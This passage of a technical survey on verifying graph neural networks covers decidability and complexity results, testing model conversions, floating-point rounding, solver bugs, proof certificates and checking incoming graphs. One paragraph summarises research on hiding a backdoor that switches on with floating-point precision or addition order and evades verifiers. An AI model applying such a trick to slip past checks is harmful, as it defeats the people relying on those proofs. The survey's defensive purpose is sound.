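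In principle, a program can still find a counterexample if one exists, because it can run a complete verifier on every graph in order of size and will eventually reach one that violates the property. If no graph violates it, the search never ends. No general formula can give a size at which it is safe to stop, since such a formula would turn the search into the algorithm that the theorem rules out.

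Particular models can also be easy to verify on all graphs. For example, if every final embedding is non-negative and the score is their sum, the score is non-negative on every graph. The theorem only rules out a method that works for every model and every property. It also does not apply when the graphs to check are those within a budget of edge changes from a known graph, because there are finitely many of them. Finding an attack is then decidable, though NP-complete in the cases described earlier.

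Verifying predictions about single nodes is no longer guaranteed to be decidable if the property can require one node to be connected to all the others. Such a node can collect information from the entire graph, so the same construction works. Decima's summary of the whole cluster has a similar role. The theorem concerns a different kind of model, so it does not settle the question for Decima, but it suggests that a proof for every possible set of jobs would need to use something specific about the scheduler.

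### Restrictions that make the problem decidable

The construction depends on unlimited graphs, exact numbers and a sum over all nodes. Later papers relax some of these conditions and examine how hard the problem becomes. *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (Benedikt, Lu and Tan, 2024) keeps exact numbers and studies how the activation function affects the answer. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) limits every value to a fixed number of bits. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) also uses a fixed number of bits but allows a global readout, a sum over all nodes that can be used in every round.

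The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a counterexample exists among graphs of any size when the network uses sum aggregation and nodes can have any number of neighbours.

| Numbers | Activation | Global readout | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, input features 0 or 1 | Truncated ReLU | No | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact, input features 0 or 1, directed graphs | ReLU | No | NEXPTIME-complete |
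| Exact, input features 0 or 1, undirected graphs | ReLU | No | Undecidable |
| Fixed number of bits | ReLU and most others | No | PSPACE-complete |
| Fixed number of bits, no wrap-around | ReLU and most others | Yes | NEXPTIME-complete |

A problem in PSPACE can be solved using memory that grows at most polynomially with input size, but all known algorithms for the hardest such problems take exponential time in the worst case. NEXPTIME resembles NP, except that a solution may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. NEXPTIME-complete problems are provably harder than anything in NP.

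#### Exact numbers

Truncated ReLU, min(1, max(0, x)), caps the output at 1. Schwarzentruber (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks*, explains that this helps because it limits the values an embedding can take. If all the weights are multiples of 1/M and the input features are 0 or 1, every entry of an embedding after t rounds is a multiple of 1/Mᵗ between 0 and 1. With M = 2 and three rounds, for example, each entry has only nine possible values.

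A node's neighbours then affect the model only through how many of them have each value, so the model can be translated into a formula in a logic that compares counts of neighbours. A statement in this logic might be "the number of hydrogen neighbours is twice the number of carbon neighbours". The property is written as a formula in the same logic. To verify it, an algorithm combines the two formulas and checks whether any graph could satisfy the input condition while the model gives a forbidden output.

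The output of ordinary ReLU has no upper limit, so an embedding can store how many neighbours a node has, and the next round can add up these numbers. A model can then test whether a node has at least as many red nodes as blue nodes two steps away, which the counting logic cannot express.

On directed graphs the problem is still decidable. A node can send a message without receiving one back, so an algorithm can work out which embeddings a sender could have and then consider all the sums that any number of senders could produce. If the number of layers is fixed, the problem becomes NP-complete. On an undirected graph, each neighbour also receives messages from the node, so the neighbour's later embeddings depend on the node's own. The algorithm can no longer choose the senders' embeddings independently, and the problem becomes undecidable. Sälzer and Lange's tree method still works on undirected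 graphs because it assumes a limit on the number of neighbours.

#### A fixed number of bits

Real programs store each number in a fixed number of bits, such as 32 or 8, so every embedding has finitely many possible values whatever the activation function. Sälzer and colleagues call such models quantized. Their result requires only that a program can compute the arithmetic and the activation function in polynomial memory, which is true of ReLU in the usual number formats, and it holds with or without a limit on the number of neighbours.

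In one example from the paper, a model gives each account on a social network a bot score of ReLU(x/125), where x is the number of messages the account sends per minute. The property to verify is that every account with x of at least 100 scores at least 0.6. It holds on every graph because these accounts score at least 0.8. If the required score were 0.9, an account with x = 100 would be a counterexample.

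The algorithm searches for a counterexample by building a graph outward from the target node. It guesses a value for each intermediate result at that node, creates neighbours whose messages add up to the guessed sum, and repeats the process for each neighbour. If two requirements conflict, it goes back and tries another guess. It explores one branch of the tree at a time and discards the finished ones, so it needs only polynomial memory.

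The problem is PSPACE-complete even with three-bit numbers, and also when each node receives messages from at most two others. Fixing the number of layers helps more than lowering precision. If the limit on neighbours is also small, any counterexample fits into a tree of manageable size, and verifying a property is in coNP, where a false claim always has a short counterexample. Sälzer and colleagues implemented the search for counterexamples in a Python prototype.

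#### Adding a global readout

When numbers are stored in a fixed number of bits, verification becomes decidable even for a model that sums over the whole graph. The proof of undecidability needed position numbers that could grow without limit, which fixed-width numbers cannot do. Chernobrovkin and colleagues assume that the arithmetic saturates, so a sum too large to store is set to the largest storable value instead of wrapping around to a negative one.

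The algorithm sorts nodes into types by the value each step of the computation takes at the node. The number of types is finite but exponential. The algorithm then looks for a number of nodes of each type that makes all the local and global sums correct. This search can take exponential time even after a correct guess.

No method can avoid this computational burden in general, because even the smallest counterexample may be very large. Chernobrovkin and colleagues use numbers of about 2n bits to construct properties whose only counterexamples contain a 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ grid. With 32-bit numbers, the grid can have more than a billion nodes.

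The properties to be verified relate a graph's structure to the model's output. For a model that labels power plants as essential, one property might be that every plant serving over a thousand users gets the label, and another that every plant with the label has at least three substations. The specification language can express both and can also compare totals over the whole graph.

A less realistic assumption in the analysis is that equal values are grouped and added in a fixed order. The order can change the result of a floating-point sum, and Chernobrovkin and colleagues acknowledge that some implementations may therefore not match the theory exactly. In their tests, models with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers stayed close to full-precision accuracy, so restricting the number of bits need not make a model useless.

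For graphs with at most N nodes, finding a counterexample is NP-complete, since a program can guess a graph and run the model on it. Chernobrovkin and colleagues built a prototype for this case that translates a trained model into C code and passes it to ESBMC, a verifier for C programs. The prototype supports only some activation functions, and its running time increased dramatically when going from one node to two. They call finding a practical method for graphs without a size limit a challenge for future research.

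For properties that must hold on graphs of every size, checking each tree of incoming paths with an ordinary verifier looks more practical than using any of these prototypes. This applies only when the prediction is about a single node, there are few rounds of message passing, and each node has few neighbours.

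## Checking that the proof applies to the deployed model

A verifier proves a statement about the network it receives, in the arithmetic it assumes. That network may differ from the deployed model because the conversion introduced an error or because the deployed program rounds its numbers. The verifier may also contain errors. Even a correct proof about the right model does not cover graphs outside the property's input set.

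### Testing the conversion

The basic test is to run the original model and the unrolled network on the same graph and features, and compare every embedding after every round. Comparing only the predicted class would miss many mistakes, because an incorrectly unrolled network often still predicts the same class as the original. Running both in double precision keeps rounding differences tiny, so a larger difference points to a mistake, and the first round where it appears is the place to start looking.

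Graphs from the training data may never trigger some mistakes, so testers should build graphs that do.

| Case | Typical mistake | Test graph |
|---|---|---|
| Edge direction | Sending messages backwards | One-way edges |
| No incoming edges | Dividing by zero | An isolated node |
| Self-loops | Dropping them or adding them twice | A node with and without one |
| Masked rounds | Updating nodes that the program skips | Paths of different lengths |
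| Equal scores | Picking a different winner | Two identical jobs |

Testing on an undirected graph cannot reveal reversed edges. On the small directed star used earlier, where a and b both point to c, the correct network gives e_c = 2 when all features are 1, while a network with the edges reversed gives e_c = 1.

Isolated nodes matter even if the original graph has none, because edge deletions allowed by the property can create them. The Cora graph in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* has two incoming edges per node on average, so a budget of 2 is often enough to remove all of a node's incoming edges. When a node receives no messages, RobLight and GNNEV both set the maximum to 0, and GNNEV also sets the mean to 0. The conversion algorithm printed in Nguyen and colleagues' paper divides by the number of neighbours and has no separate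 case for zero.

Decima's implementation uses masked rounds, which update only some nodes, so it may compute something different from the published formula. In that formula, a leaf's embedding is g(0) plus its features, and g(0) is generally not zero, but a program that never updates the leaves would use the features alone.

Ties are common in scheduling because two identical jobs always get the same score. The strategy-proofness property rules out only a strictly higher score for the liar's job. If the program breaks a tie in the liar's favour, the lie can succeed despite the proof.

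Agreement on random inputs is evidence that the conversion is correct, but not proof. Suppose the update rule subtracted 1.9 instead of 1, so that the star computes e_c = x_c + ReLU(x_a + x_b − 1.9), and the converter lost the edge from a. The outputs would differ only when x_a + x_b exceeds 1.9, which happens for one random input in 200. A hundred random tests would miss the lost edge about 61% of the time.

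Comparing the values that enter the ReLU would reveal the lost edge on the first test in which x_a is not zero. If the messages are linear, these values are an affine function of the previous round's embeddings, so testers can determine the function completely by feeding in the all-zero vector and then setting one entry at a time to 1. For a graph of 100 nodes with vectors of length 16, this takes 1,601 inputs per round. The result applies only to that graph, and it assumes that the program doesn't switch to a different routine for other inputs.

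### Exact numbers and floating-point numbers

Most of the proofs described so far assume exact real numbers, but programs normally use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. A single-precision number has 24 significant binary digits, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. If a node adds the messages 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 in that order, the sum is therefore 0, whereas adding the two large messages first gives the correct sum of 1.

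Renumbering the nodes makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic it can change the output by changing the order of addition. Unrolling can also change the output, because the original program may add the neighbours' vectors and then multiply by W₂, whereas the unrolled network multiplies each vector by W₂ before adding.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can invalidate a robustness proof. They started with 64 images that MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming, had proved robust. They dimmed each image until the proof only just succeeded, used the verifier to find the input closest to an attack, and made tiny random changes to it. Across five implementations of the same network layers, they found real attacks in 82 of 320 cases, 32 of them on an implementation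 that trades accuracy for speed.

Those images were at the edge of what the verifier could prove. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found much less trouble away from that edge. For three normally trained image classifiers, a search at the usual perturbation sizes refuted no robustness certificates. False certificates appeared only for perturbations of about two millionths or less.

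The results changed when Murray altered the weights of the MNIST classifier so that large constants entered one layer and cancelled in the next. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The search then refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates that a formally verified program had issued using exact arithmetic. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with similar changes, it refuted 7.9% of certificates.

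Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that an attacker can use the same weakness to hide a backdoor. They added a neuron that switches the backdoor on depending on the floating-point precision or the order of addition. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another network's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same graphics processor when the batch size rose from 1 to 10. All ten verifier configurations they tested missed a backdoor that depended on precision. These included DeepPoly, which vegas uses for its bounds, and β-CROWN, a forerunner of the competition winner α,β-CROWN. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed program would still round.

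A sound proof needs a margin that covers rounding error. Murray's certifier bounds how far the rounded outputs can differ from the exact ones over the whole input set, and requires the winning score's lead to include an extra margin that covers this difference. It takes milliseconds per input. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but not the Python program that implements it. The certifier handles only dense feed-forward networks, so applying the idea to a graph neural network would mean bounding the rounding error in the program that performs the message passing.

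Nodes with many neighbours would need the most care. When a program adds n single-precision numbers, in any order, the rounding error is at most about (n − 1)·2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For ten messages of size 10, this bound is about 0.00005. For 1,000 such messages, it is about 0.6, and later layers can magnify the error. Actual errors are usually far smaller.

Jia and Rinard warn against guessing a margin, for example by proving robustness to slightly larger changes than necessary. They suggest quantisation, which stores values as scaled whole numbers, as one alternative. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order unless a number overflows, so a quantised program can match the verifier's arithmetic exactly.

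Software verifiers can also check the program's code, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight of these tools on 912 tasks. Without a special model of the C mathematics library, ESBMC settled 162 tasks and made no mistakes. CBMC gave 371 correct answers but also reported 121 true properties as false. PeSCo made the more dangerous error of reporting ten false properties as true.

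### When the solver is wrong

GNNEV gives its solver one set of constraints that describes both the allowed graphs and the forbidden outputs. If the solver returns "infeasible", meaning that nothing can satisfy all the constraints, GNNEV classifies the prediction as robust. If the solver's result is wrong, an attack exists and the proof of robustness is false.

RobLight's developers avoided the Gurobi version of SCIP-MPNN because of a solver error. Hojny and colleagues trace the error to a bug in Gurobi, which reported several problems as infeasible even though the solver SCIP had found solutions to them. A later release of Gurobi fixed the bug.

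Hojny and colleagues kept the faulty version for their experiments and worked around the bug by loosening one constraint by 10⁻¹¹. Gurobi then frequently returned solutions that violated constraints by more than its tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Hojny and colleagues excluded every case in which the solvers gave inconsistent answers. At the tightest local budget, this removed 85 of 6,000 cases on ENZYMES and 291 of 1,880 on MUTAG.

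Some false reports of infeasibility are easy to catch. SCIP-MPNN looks for the smallest margin over all allowed graphs, and the unchanged graph is always allowed, so a result of "infeasible" is always wrong. GNNEV also requires a forbidden output, which rules out the unchanged graph, but that graph satisfies all the other constraints. Solving the problem without the output requirement is therefore a quick test of those constraints, because the problem must then be feasible.

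When the features are fixed and the budget is small, testers can also run the model on every allowed graph and compare the results with the verifier's output. This comparison can expose mistakes in the verifier's bounds. Anyone reimplementing RobLight from the paper would need such a test, because the printed formula for the lower bound on a mean appears to take a maximum where it should take a minimum.

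### Certificates that a separate program can check

To check a refutation, testers need only confirm that the counterexample meets the property's conditions and run the original model on it in its deployed arithmetic. A proof provides no such input, but a verifier can supply a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that only this checker then needs to be verified. Verifying a mature verifier directly would be nearly infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025).

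The claim about the two-input network in the introduction was that y never exceeds 1.5 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. When x₁ ≥ x₂, y equals x₁ − x₂. Adding the constraints x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0 gives y ≤ 1, which contradicts y > 1.5. A certificate for this claim might list the cases and, for each case, the constraints to add and their multipliers. The checker would repeat the arithmetic exactly and confirm that the cases cover every input.

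Existing tools that produce certificates for feed-forward networks could also be used on a graph neural network unrolled on a fixed graph. Marabou can produce proofs, but its checker is part of Marabou. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a solver for logical formulas and writes the proofs in a standard format that an independent checker can read. The paper reports valid proofs in the vast majority of cases.

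Certificates can become very large because they must cover every case the verifier checked. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shrinks them by removing intermediate results that the final proof does not need. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a certificate with one part that proves the property for a simplified network and another that proves the simplification covers the original. A certificate for the node abstraction in vegas would likewise have to show that the artificial embedding covers all the real ones.

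When edges can change, mixed-integer methods can in principle supply certificates, as Liu and colleagues note, but a "robust" verdict from GNNEV still depends on Gurobi being right that the constraints are infeasible. RobLight supplies no certificates, but its developers could make it save its search tree. A checker could then recompute the bounds at the end of each branch and confirm that the branches cover every graph within the budget. The average growth rate that RobLight's developers report for Cora with sum aggregation implies about 3,800 search steps for 40 candidate edges, which would be easy to store. The average covers only tasks that every version of the tool could solve, so harder tasks could need far more steps.

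### Checking the graph that arrives

The deployed program should test whether each incoming graph belongs to the input set before relying on a proof. It should also confirm that the number of rounds, the feature scaling and the weights match those of the verified model, since retraining changes the weights and therefore requires a new proof.

For a proof on a fixed graph, the incoming graph must match the verified one after renaming the nodes, and every feature must be in range. If nodes have lasting identities, as accounts do, the program can compare edge lists. For a proof with a budget, the program checks that the number of changes is within the budget and that each change involves a candidate edge. If a model with K rounds classifies one node, the program can ignore changes too far from that node to affect the result.

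An attacker may have altered the graph before the program receives it. Suppose a fraudster has deleted two edges. To show that this did not change the prediction, a new proof about the received graph must allow those edges to be added back, so that it covers the original graph. The Cora results described earlier allow only deletions, so they could not provide this assurance.

If the graph fails the test, the program can try to verify it immediately, use a simpler rule or send the case to a person. RobLight is fast enough to verify small models that classify nodes immediately, but vegas is too slow for a scheduler that has to act at once.

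A scheduler could instead fall back on running jobs in order of arrival, which is strategy-proof by itself. But switching between Decima and this rule can give users a new reason to lie. Suppose a user's job arrived first but Decima would run it last. The user could force the switch, and have the job run first, by reporting a duration outside the verified range. The proof therefore has to cover the whole system, including the switch.

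### What a verification report must state

- **Graphs:** the exact graph or set of graphs, including any candidate edges and limits on size or neighbours.
- **Features:** the range of each feature, with its units and scaling.
- **Budget:** the global and local limits on edge changes, and whether they cover additions as well as deletions.
- **Objective:** the forbidden outputs, the rival classes checked and the treatment of ties.
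- **Model:** the version of the weights, the number and order of updates, the aggregation function and its value when no messages arrive.
- **Arithmetic:** the precision and order of operations in the deployed program, and whether the proof allows for rounding.
- **Verifier:** the versions of the tool and solver, the time and memory limits, and any certificate.
- **Results:** the numbers proved, refuted and unknown, and whether each counterexample worked on the original model.
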